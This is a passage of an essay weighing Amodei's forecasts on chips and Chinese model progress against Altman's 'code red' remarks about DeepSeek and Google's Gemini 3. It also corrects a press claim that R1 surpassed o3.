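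Amodei cared about chips because he thought they would determine who had the best models. The evidence on that point is much less favourable to him. Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Some people expected the gap to grow, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that it could reach up to nine months. Even that would be well short of the two-year lead Amodei had hoped for. It is too early to judge his forecast of a "unipolar" world, because it concerned AI smarter than almost all humans, which he expected in 2026 or 2027.

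### Altman's code reds

In December 2025, Altman spoke of OpenAI's earlier "code red" over DeepSeek while the company was in another one over Google's Gemini 3. PC Gamer reported that he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz he expected OpenAI to declare a code red "once maybe twice a year for a long time".

Altman's December remarks made R1 sound like the first in a series of routine scares. It had seemed more serious in January 2025, when he admitted that OpenAI's lead was shrinking and said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. He also had reason to sound calm in December, when, according to Big Technology's *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, he was explaining how OpenAI would pay for more than $1 trillion of infrastructure commitments.

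Altman seemed less relaxed in Fortune's reporting that month. A person briefed on OpenAI's thinking said that he viewed a new competitor like a "pandemic", to fight immediately and forcefully before it got much traction. "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen," Altman has said. On 27 January, by contrast, he had posted that it was "legit invigorating" to have a new competitor. He may have meant both, since people can enjoy a contest they badly want to win, but the later remark better matches what OpenAI did.

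OpenAI's response to Google was also easier to see from outside. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in mid-December, within weeks of Gemini 3's launch. Nobody has identified a model that OpenAI released early because of DeepSeek.

Some later accounts overstate R1's capabilities. In its article on the code reds, Windows Central wrote that DeepSeek had surpassed OpenAI's o3 on a wide range of benchmarks. R1 roughly matched o1, and OpenAI had not yet released o3 when the code red over DeepSeek began.
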